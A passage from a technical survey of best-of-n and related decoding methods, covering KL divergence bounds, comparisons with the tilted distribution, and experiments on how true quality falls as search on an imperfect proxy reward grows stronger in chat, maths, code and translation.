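| Rényi, order α | log(n^α/(α(n−1)+1))/(α−1) | 2.11 (α = 2) | 6.22 (α = 2) |

Total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, has the most direct meaning. Best-of-16 can change the share of responses with a given property by at most 78 percentage points. The chi-squared divergence gives extra weight to responses that become much more likely, and for large n it grows about as fast as n/2. Forward KL, which reverses the roles of the two distributions, grows almost as fast as n because best-of-n nearly eliminates the low-scoring responses that the reference model still produces. As α increases, the Rényi bound approaches log n, the logarithm of the n-fold cap.

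### How close best-of-n comes to the tilted distribution

For a given KL divergence, the tilted distribution has the highest possible expected reward. Best-of-n often comes close. In the small tree, best-of-4 has an expected reward of 0.637, while the tilted distribution with the same KL divergence reaches 0.646. For best-of-16, the figures are 0.851 and 0.853.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that a small gap in reward also means a small gap between the distributions. If a method has no more KL divergence than the tilted distribution and its expected reward is within ε of the tilted distribution's, then its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most βε. At n = 16 in the small tree, this bound is 0.011 nats.

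#### When the two agree exactly

Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n u^(n−1), and the tilted distribution multiplies it by e^(βr)/Z_β. The two factors are equal for every response when

$$r=b+\frac{n-1}{\beta}\log u$$

where b is the highest possible reward. For samples from the reference model, the shortfall b − r then follows an exponential distribution with mean (n−1)/β. Most samples score fairly close to the maximum, and a few score far below it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for n of at least 2 and rewards without ties, this is the only case of exact agreement.

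They also tested how closely the two distributions still match when the vocabulary is finite. With d equally likely one-token responses and rewards of the same form, the KL divergence between them is approximately n/(8(n−2)d²). For n = 10 and d = 100, that is about 0.00002 nats.

Other reward distributions give a larger gap. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilted distribution raises the average reward by exactly σ√(2·KL). Mroueh proves that no method can achieve a larger increase at the same KL divergence when the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

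| n | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Highest gain at the same KL | KL from best-of-n to the tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 0.68 |

Best-of-n gets 92% to 94% of the possible gain. But its distribution differs more from the tilted distribution as n grows, because the rewards of the samples it selects become less spread out, while the tilted distribution's rewards stay as spread out as the reference model's.

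#### Results for long responses

Yang and colleagues proved that, for responses of m tokens, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, tends to zero as m grows. This holds when the number of draws is e^(mδ), where δ is a KL budget per token. The proof makes two strong assumptions, that the model chooses every token independently of the others and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for the tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to Markov models with rewards that depend on pairs of neighbouring states.

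Dividing by m makes the result weaker than it may sound, because the total divergence can still grow as long as it grows more slowly than the response length. The number of samples is also a problem, since a budget of 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens requires about 22,000. In addition, a trained reward model's score for a whole answer doesn't generally split into local scores, so the theorems offer an explanation of why best-of-n does well but don't guarantee that it will in a real chatbot.

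Yang and colleagues also compared the two methods numerically on single choices with random probabilities and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between the methods never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. They found the first result striking, but it may be due to how they generated the rewards. Each reward is the logarithm of an outcome's probability under a second random distribution. If they generated that distribution by scaling uniform random numbers to sum to 1, the rewards have almost exactly the form that makes the two methods agree. Normally distributed rewards would have given a much larger divergence.

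A bound for finite n would be more useful than a limit. For rewards between −M and M and n = e^Δ, Mroueh bounds the KL divergence from best-of-n to the tilted distribution that has KL divergence Δ from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\ \le\ \sqrt{2\pi}\,M\beta\,\frac{e^{2M\beta}-1}{\sqrt n}$$

As n grows, β has to grow too, which offsets the √n in the bound's denominator. A tilted distribution's KL divergence is at most 2Mβ, so reaching Δ = log n requires e^(2Mβ) to be at least n. The bound is therefore at least 13 nats for n = 16 and increases from there, which is too loose to show how close the two distributions are. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives finite-n bounds for a variant that picks one of the n responses at random, with higher-reward responses more likely to be picked. Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random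 number of responses, is another attempt to get closer to the tilted distribution.

#### Judging by win rate

People usually give feedback by comparing responses, so the scale of a reward can be arbitrary. Gui and colleagues therefore use the win rate, the probability that a method's response has a higher reward than a sample from the reference model. Without ties, the win rate of best-of-n is n/(n+1), because the n candidates and the reference sample are all draws from the same model, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward.

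The win rate is the average of u, so the distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence is the tilted distribution with u in place of the reward. Gui and colleagues calculate that the win rate of best-of-n is never more than one percentage point below this optimum. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal distribution wins 67.6%. At n = 16, both win 94.1%.

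This result is stronger than those for expected reward because it holds for any reward distribution without ties. A win here means a higher score on the reward that best-of-n selects on, which may be a poor guide to what people would prefer.

### Choosing one block at a time

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced blockwise best-of-K in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. It is the chunk search from the previous section with one surviving prefix and K continuations per block.

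Each block is a separate best-of-K choice, and the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences of its parts. For m blocks, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\ \le\ m\left(\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}\right)$$

With K = 4 and ten blocks, the bound is 6.4 nats. Ordinary best-of-4 generates the same number of tokens but has a bound of 0.64 nats. Best-of-n would need nearly 1,600 complete responses for its bound to reach 6.4 nats. The cap on how much selection can multiply a response's probability also rises, from 4 to 4^10, or about a million, because selection can favour the response in each of the ten blocks.

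Beirami and colleagues prove this bound without any conditions on the value estimates. An inaccurate value function can therefore move the output as far as an accurate one while gaining much less reward. In a mild example from the small tree, choosing one-token blocks by mean reward with K = 4 gives a KL divergence of 0.51 nats, the same as best-of-4. The expected reward is only 0.57, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4, because mean rewards favour B. The bound for two blocks is 1.27 nats, so it can also be far above the actual divergence when blocks have few likely outcomes.

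#### What the experiments found

Mudgal and colleagues plotted results against KL divergence for a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used upper bounds on the divergence for best-of-K and blockwise search, and only considered values below 10 nats because earlier work had found strong signs of overfitting above that.

In the first experiment, the reward was response length. Blockwise search with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence, with about an eighth as many candidates. The bound on KL divergence is 2.93 nats for best-of-50 and 0.96 nats per block for K = 6, which implies roughly three blocks per response. Best-of-K also produced longer responses than PPO at a given KL divergence, even though PPO explicitly optimises a trade-off between length and KL divergence.

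Blockwise search did less well when the goal was harder to predict from an unfinished response. For helpful and harmless replies, and for summaries of Reddit posts, a larger model compared each method's outputs with those of the unmodified model. Blockwise search clearly beat some of the trained models, but its win rate was lower than that of best-of-K at equal KL divergence. One likely reason is error in the value function. On test pairs of complete replies, the reward model matched human preferences 70.9% of the time, while the two value functions matched them only about 63% of the time. In the length experiment, the value function with noisier predictions also gave worse results in blockwise search.

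Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL divergence. Some of this difference may come from the measurement, because the bound overstates the true divergence most when blocks are short and a few continuations dominate. Mudgal and colleagues did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens.

Comparisons at equal computation tend to favour blockwise search. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 16-token blocks with complete responses of 256 tokens on 1,024 prompts, using the worst-case reward across several objectives. Blockwise search with K = 4 did better than best-of-16 while generating a quarter as many tokens. But the KL bound is 10.2 nats for 16 blocks with K = 4, compared with 1.84 nats for best-of-16. Part of the apparent efficiency gain therefore comes from greater optimisation pressure, which helps when the reward is accurate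 but is risky otherwise.

### What KL divergence misses

Greedy decoding can have a KL divergence of dozens of nats on a long response, even though it uses no reward and so doesn't select for responses that a reward model overrates. For example, if it always returns the same 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, its KL divergence is 36 nats, six times that of best-of-1,000.

KL divergence can also miss changes that readers would notice. Gui and colleagues found that trained models with similar estimated KL divergences varied widely in response length. The divergence is also difficult to estimate from samples for long text, but best-of-n has the advantage that n alone gives an upper bound on it.

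The rarity of the returned score is closer to what pressure on a reward should mean. If a share w of the reference model's samples score at least as high as the returned response, its rarity is

$$\log\frac{1}{w}$$

Guaranteeing a rarer score requires a larger KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues study a method that keeps sampling until a response reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a share w of samples reach it, this method has a KL divergence of exactly log(1/w), which is the minimum for any method that always meets the threshold.

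The two measures differ a lot in the small tree. Greedy decoding here always breaks its tie in favour of A c2.

| Method | KL (nats) | Average rarity (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Greedy decoding | 2.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam search, width 2 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 5 | 1.07 | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.45 | 2.06 | 0.85 |
| Sampling until the reward is 1 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 1 |

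Greedy decoding moves as far from the reference model as a search that always finds a response with the highest reward, but it returns a response with the lowest reward.

Average rarity isn't zero for ordinary sampling. Without ties, a single sample averages 1 nat, and best-of-n averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 3.38 nats at n = 16 and 7.49 at n = 1,000. Only the excess over 1 nat reflects selection. Rarity also depends on the reward model used, so a decoder that doesn't optimise the reward can still get a high value by luck.

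The table below compares the methods for long responses without ties. Its last column gives the average share of reference samples that score at least as high as the returned response.

| Method | KL (nats) | Largest increase in a response's probability | Samples scoring as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 16 times | 1 in 17 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 times | 1 in 1,001 |
| Sampling until the top 1/16 | 2.77 | 16 times | 1 in 32 |
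| Blockwise best-of-4, ten blocks | up to 6.4 | up to about a million times | depends on the value function |
| One fixed response, 100 tokens at 1 nat each | 100 | e^100 times | depends on the response |

The threshold method needs 16 draws on average to find a response in the top 1/16, the same number as best-of-16. It wins 96.9% of comparisons with a reference sample, while best-of-16 wins 94.1%, but it has a higher KL divergence. If it accepts the top 16% instead, it needs about six draws on average, its KL divergence matches that of best-of-16, and its win rate falls to 92.0%. The threshold method therefore wins more often than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but less often at the same KL divergence.

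When a value function guides decoding token by token, the optimisation pressure depends on the weight given to that function and has no comparable limit from the number of draws.

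## What happens to true quality as search on a proxy gets stronger?

True quality usually improves over the first few candidates. With more search it often levels off or falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers have found versions of this pattern in general instructions, maths, code and translation. The turning point varies widely, and some experiments never reached one.

The small tree from the first section can reproduce the pattern. If A c1 again has a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of 0.2, and the two rewards agree everywhere else, best-of-n gives these averages.

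| n | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.20 |

The first few draws mostly replace worthless responses with B c1, which improves true quality. Later draws mostly replace B c1 with A c1, and from 33 draws on, best-of-n does worse than a single sample.

### A test with a known true reward

Tracing this curve with human judges is expensive because every point needs many ratings, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of the judges.

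1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defines the true reward.
2. For 100,000 pairs of responses, the response with the higher gold score counts as the better one.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learn from 90,000 of these comparisons.
4. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters writes n responses to each prompt. Best-of-n returns the one with the highest proxy reward, and the gold model scores it.

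The gold reward rose and then fell as n increased. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the reference model follows the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, and it returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Best-of-n takes a long time to get there, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak came at n = 100, or 3.6 nats, the curve would return to zero at 14.5 nats, which takes about five million samples.

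Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a fit to only the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward declined less. With α fixed, halving β would double the peak gain and move the peak to four times the KL divergence. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the search because its responses were already better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

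#### The contrast with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also trained the language model on the proxy reward with PPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. The gold reward again rose and fell, but along a different curve:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

This curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to decline. The two methods look more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

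A KL penalty during training raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so its effect was much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

#### What the gold model misses

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters selected these answers.

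| n | Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selected the right answer, but best-of-100 did not. However, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so the gold reward is itself only a proxy for what people want. The experiment can't detect a decline in real quality that comes from errors in the gold model. If the proxies share some of those errors, real quality could fall sooner than the gold reward.

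#### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

True quality can keep rising with more search even when the proxy has random errors. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed. The expected gain in true reward is then a fixed share of the gain in proxy reward, equal to the true reward's share of the proxy's variance. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, the expected true reward rises by half as much as the proxy reward, so more search always helps on average.

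Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Selection then favours answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them.

### Maths verifiers

An earlier sign of overoptimisation came from OpenAI's work on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They sampled many solutions from a 6-billion-parameter model and returned the one the verifier scored highest. They measured true quality by whether that solution's final answer was right.

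Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. Drawing more samples doesn't remove any correct solutions from the pool, so the drop comes from how the verifier chooses among them. They suggest that a large enough search eventually finds wrong solutions with very high verifier scores.

They also tried a majority vote among the highest-scoring solutions. With 100 samples, a vote among only the top three to five worked best. With 3,200 samples, the best number was about 30. A single overrated solution can get the highest score, but it has little influence on a vote among 30.

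#### Searching step by step

Choosing at every step optimizes the proxy more strongly than choosing once among complete solutions. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a version of PaLM 2 on 500 competition-level problems from the MATH benchmark. They again judged solutions by their final answers.

The proxy was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Snell and colleagues first trained one on existing human labels for GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-n easily found flaws in it. They then trained another on PaLM 2's solutions, labeling each step with the share of completions from it that reached the right answer. Its scores therefore estimate the mean reward of completions, one of the value functions discussed earlier.

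Their beam search is the chunk search described earlier, with each chunk being one step of the solution. In each of up to 40 rounds, it keeps the best N/M of N candidates and samples M continuations of each. They compared it with best-of-n at budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse than best-of-n.

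The overall averages combine very different results for easy and hard problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the unaided model solved them.

| Problems | Beam search as the budget grows from 4 to 256 |
|---|---|
| Two easiest groups | Accuracy falls, while best-of-n shows no such decline |
| Next two groups | Consistently more accurate than best-of-n |
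| Hardest group | Little progress with either method |

On easy problems, the model often finds the right answer without help, so a stronger search can't improve results much and has more chances to select solutions that the proxy overrates. Some of the solutions it selected ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder problems, correct solutions are rare, and guidance at each step makes them easier to find.

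Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search, which completes a few more steps before scoring each candidate. It generally did worst at a given budget, and they see this as further evidence of overoptimisation. The extra computation is an equally good explanation. Looking three steps ahead uses four times as much computation per candidate, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates.

### Code that passes its tests

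A proxy that only accepts or rejects behaves differently, because search can't raise its score once a solution passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that a model keeps rewriting until one passes a set of unit tests. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, as the proxy, and a much larger set of hidden tests to measure true quality.

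Suppose each attempt at a task is correct with probability a, wrong but accepted with probability b, and rejected otherwise. An accepted program is then correct with probability a/(a + b), however many attempts the model makes, so accuracy has a ceiling even with unlimited computation. For several weaker models, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

Accuracy alone never falls in this set-up, since a wrong program replaces no program at all. Stroebl and colleagues got a downturn by charging for accepted bugs. If a correct program earns 1 and an accepted bug costs c, the expected reward for one task after up to K attempts is

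$$\frac{a-cb}{a+b}\left(1-(1-a-b)^K\right)$$

The sign of this expression does not depend on K, so for any single task it is best either to keep trying or not to start. A turning point appears only for a mixture of tasks.

For example, if half the tasks are easy (a = 0.5, b = 0), half are hard (a = 0.01, b = 0.02), and c = 4, the average reward peaks at 0.34 after three attempts and falls to −0.66 after 200. The first attempts solve most of the easy tasks, and later ones mainly add bugs on the hard tasks.

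In experiments with up to 200 attempts on HumanEval, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models when the penalty for a bug was four times the reward for a correct program. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. For some models, such as those in the Code Llama family, accepted bugs increased slowly, so the best number was much higher when the penalty was low. How soon the downturn comes therefore depends partly on the penalty chosen.

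Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that stronger models produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks more often. Both can be true if the warning is about the share of wrong outputs that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass. About 29% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

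*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also reports that adding more language-model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if the judges tend to miss the same errors.

### Translation metrics

Human ratings of translations provide direct evidence. Many translation systems now choose among candidates with a learned metric, a model trained to predict human ratings. One way is to use minimum Bayes risk decoding, the method Eikema and Aziz suggested, with a learned metric to measure similarity between samples.

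In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this decoding method to look for flaws in COMET, a widely used learned metric. They drew 100 samples per sentence from models translating between English and German, then manually checked the numbers that a script had marked as mistranslated.

| Metric used for selection | Numbers mistranslated |
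|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

BLEU and chrF++ measure overlapping words and characters, so they penalise a wrong digit. In one example, decoding with COMET changed the year a musician left his band from 1970 to 1980. Training COMET on additional artificial examples reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. Amrhein and Sennrich's results show which weaknesses in COMET the search exploits, but they tested only one number of samples, so the results don't show how much search it takes to make translations worse.

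#### Gains that human raters don't see

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested many more metrics with 128 samples per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They measured true quality with professional-style error annotation, in which raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs.

Decoding with MetricX, another learned metric, lowered MetricX's own predicted error from 1.58 to 0.66, averaged over all the languages tested. It also raised scores on XCOMET-XXL, a different learned metric, from 82.3 to 85.5. But the human raters generally saw no improvement over greedy decoding from any single metric, and in four combinations of metric and language pair, they found the selected translations significantly worse.

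In Chinese–English translations of user reviews, for example, the human error score for fluency fell from 0.51 to 0.22 with MetricX, but the score for accuracy errors rose from 1.23 to 2.36. One translation changed a seller who had not yet shipped an item into one who did not have it in stock. Both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL gave this fluent but inaccurate translation a very good score.

Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen with a single metric to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that their results differ because of the translation model they used. Raters scored Gemini's greedy translations above the human reference translations for all six language pairs, so selection had less room to improve fluency, while the metrics' blind spots remained. Only one rater marked each passage, so small differences are uncertain.

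#### Checking with another metric

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, show why a second automatic metric is a poor check. For English–Chinese, they selected among 20 candidates from Tower-v2, a language model specialised in translation.

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
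| Selection with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Selection with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Each learned metric rose when the decoder used it to select translations. CometKiwi, also a learned metric, rose both times, while the two overlap measures fell by 3 to 5 points. Learned metrics have similar training data and architectures, so they probably share errors, and CometKiwi's rise does not prove that the translations improved. The fall in overlap does not prove that they got worse either, because a good translation can use different words from the reference.

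Human ratings are again more informative. In the 2024 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, a version of Tower-v2 that selected with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings. Pombal and colleagues got similar results with 50 candidates and with a larger model. Selecting from as few as 20 candidates therefore distorted the scores, though this does not show at what number of candidates real quality began to fall.

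### Later tests and cases without a decline

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of quality, this curve had half the error of one quadratic in KL divergence. A curve quadratic in d, essentially the formula for best-of-n, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore confirm that quality can rise and fall, but not the exact shape of the curve.

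The effect of more preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but did not find a precise law for its effect.

Faria and Smith (2025) used a more recent reward model and found that best-of-n was less accurate than a plain majority vote. Their experiments don't show whether best-of-n would have been more accurate with fewer responses.

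Snell and colleagues saw no decline in accuracy with best-of-n on easy maths problems, which may have several explanations. They sampled at most 256 solutions, whereas accuracy in the GSM8K experiment began to fall only after 400. They also added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, so a single overrated solution could rarely win. Finally, they trained the reward model on solutions from the model it was scoring. The version trained on GPT-4's solutions was much easier to exploit.

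Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. The results for larger proxies suggest that current reward models may allow more search before true quality falls. But current language models give better responses without search, so search has less room to improve them.

### Does weak search protect against a bad proxy?

Weak search can protect quality by limiting how far the decoder selects for the proxy's errors. Stopping at 400 samples protected quality this way on GSM8K, as did using best-of-n instead of beam search on easy MATH problems. Greedy decoding avoided the accuracy errors that learned metrics introduced into some of Gemini's translations. Ordinary beam search helps similarly when it misses the empty translations that exact search finds.

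The starting responses were already good for both the easy maths problems and the Gemini translations. They were not good for the harder MATH problems, where stronger search improved the answers even though it used the same imperfect reward model. However, a good starting model doesn't necessarily make true quality peak earlier. In the synthetic experiment, the larger language model gained less from search than the smaller one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

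Another remedy is to improve the proxy instead of weakening the search. Kovacs and colleagues kept all 128 candidates but ranked them with several metrics and chose the candidate with the best average rank. Human raters judged the translations from their best combination of metrics significantly better than those from greedy decoding. Single metrics had failed with the same number of candidates, so the improvement came from the better proxy.

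When the proxy can't be improved, the right strength of search may differ between prompts. Snell and colleagues chose the search method and its settings by each problem's difficulty, and with 16 solutions they nearly matched best-of-n with 64. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 sampled solutions per problem and did not count those samples in the comparison.

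## How much search is justified when the reward is imperfect?

More search is worthwhile as long as the responses it selects have higher true rewards as well as higher proxy rewards. Proxy scores alone can't show when true rewards stop rising, so choosing the amount of search requires further information, such as a set of responses with known true rewards or an estimate of the proxy's average error.

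A decoder can also select responses in a way that keeps additional samples from increasing the optimisation pressure. This limits the damage from rare responses that the proxy overrates, but not from overrated responses that the reference model produces often.

### When more search stops helping

As before, let u be a response's proxy rank, the share of reference samples that score no higher. Let g(u) be the average true reward of responses at that rank. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

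$$f(n)=\int_0^1 g(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

Drawing a second sample changes the expected true reward by f(2) − f(1), which equals twice the covariance between the proxy rank u and g(u), the expected true reward at that rank. Best-of-2 therefore has a higher expected true reward than a single sample exactly when true reward and proxy rank are positively correlated across ordinary samples. With very many draws, f(n) approaches the true reward of the responses that the proxy scores highest, regardless of the true reward at lower ranks.

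Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem about best-of-n and some related methods. They claim that as search gets stronger, the expected true reward either moves steadily in one direction or has exactly one turning point. They distinguish four cases by whether true reward rises or falls with proxy rank at each end of the ranking.

| Case | Among the lowest-ranked responses | Among the highest-ranked responses | Effect of more search |
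|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises or stays level | Rises or stays level | Always helps |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Helps, then hurts |
| "Reward grokking" | Falls | Rises | Hurts, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Falls or stays level | Falls or stays level | Always hurts |

Despite its name, the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem allows steady improvement in its first case. It would rule out a curve that turns more than once.

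That claim is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 in the bottom half of the proxy ranking and between ranks 0.9 and 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then has an expected true reward of 0.5ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ.

| n | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |

This curve falls, rises and falls again. The published proof relies on a theorem about averages of a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with the strength of the search. The same theorem does imply a weaker result. If g has a single peak, meaning that true reward rises with proxy rank up to some point and then falls, then f has at most one peak.

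A single peak is a reasonable assumption when the proxy is broadly right but overrates a few extreme responses. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, g(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at a rank of 12/13, or about 92%. The expected true reward of best-of-n is proportional to

$$\frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)}$$

On a scale where the best possible response scores 1, this gives 0.19 for one draw, 0.68 for 12 or 13 draws, and 0.27 for 100. At the best number of draws, n, the winner's average rank of n/(n + 1) is close to the rank where true reward is highest.

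### Finding the turning point from data

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for this point using a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy rewards to ranks and then finds the n at which a small increase would no longer change the expected true reward:

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The factor 1 + n log u is negative for ranks below e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 12, one more draw shifts probability from responses below the 92nd percentile to those above it. At the best n, the gain from the upper group offsets the loss from the lower one.

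The true rewards might come from people, or from a judge model that takes too much compute to run on every candidate. The calibration happens only once, but it may need a lot of data. About 63% of the responses that best-of-1,000 returns come from the top 0.1% of the proxy ranking, and a calibration set of 10,000 responses contains only ten of those. Estimates are therefore much less reliable for large n than for small n.

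Solving the equation can find any turning point, including a minimum. In the example with two turning points, HedgeTune could return n = 3, which is the worst choice below 50. It is safer to use the same data to estimate f(n) for every n under consideration and choose the n with the highest estimate. Even then, using one n for all prompts is a compromise, because the proxy may be accurate on some prompts and badly wrong on others.

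#### Finer control than n

In best-of-n, n must be a whole number, and going from one draw to two is already a large step. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's proxy reward. At β = 0 this is the same as sampling from the reference model, and it approaches best-of-n as β grows. A decoder can therefore draw many responses and still favor high-reward ones only slightly, but it has two settings to tune, n and β, instead of one.

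Best-of-Poisson has a single setting, μ. It draws one response plus a random number of others, taken from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The chance that all draws fall below rank u is u·e^(−μ(1−u)), so the winner's rank has the density

$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$$

When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution has a density proportional to e^(βu), which is almost the same shape as Best-of-Poisson's. Khalaf and colleagues find numerically that, at equal expected reward, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is never more than 0.007 nats above that of the tilted distribution. Ordinary best-of-n is already close, with an excess of about 0.02 nats at n = 2 to 4 and less for large n. Best-of-Poisson is probably more useful for letting μ take any value.

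The 0.007 figure applies to evenly spread rewards. Converting any reward to ranks spreads it evenly but also changes the tilted distribution, so the figure doesn't carry over to tilting by the original reward.

Being close to the tilted distribution isn't necessarily good for true reward either, because that distribution is optimal only for the proxy. In the small tree where A c1 has a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of 0.2, the tilted distribution's expected true reward is at most 0.41 for any β, while best-of-5 reaches 0.47.

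#### Tests of tuning

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a small Pythia model. They made the proxy reward equal to the true reward except at the top of the scale, where they reversed the order. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned β had about 10% higher true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Both methods used the same n, so drawing fewer responses would also give some of the gain.

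The second experiment used trained reward models as proxies. A 1.4-billion-parameter model had generated 12,600 responses to each prompt, and an established reward model supplied the true rewards. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where true reward rose and then fell with more search, all three methods could stop at or near the peak. Some proxies conflicted with the true reward from the start, and for those the best setting was no search.

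### What the size of the error guarantees

When no true rewards are available for calibration, a bound on the proxy's average error can still limit how much search is safe. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out these limits from two quantities. The first is the proxy's mean squared error on samples from the reference model p, where r̂ is the proxy reward and r* the true reward:

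$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big]$$

The second is coverage, which compares the reference model with a better distribution π* that the decoder is trying to match:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

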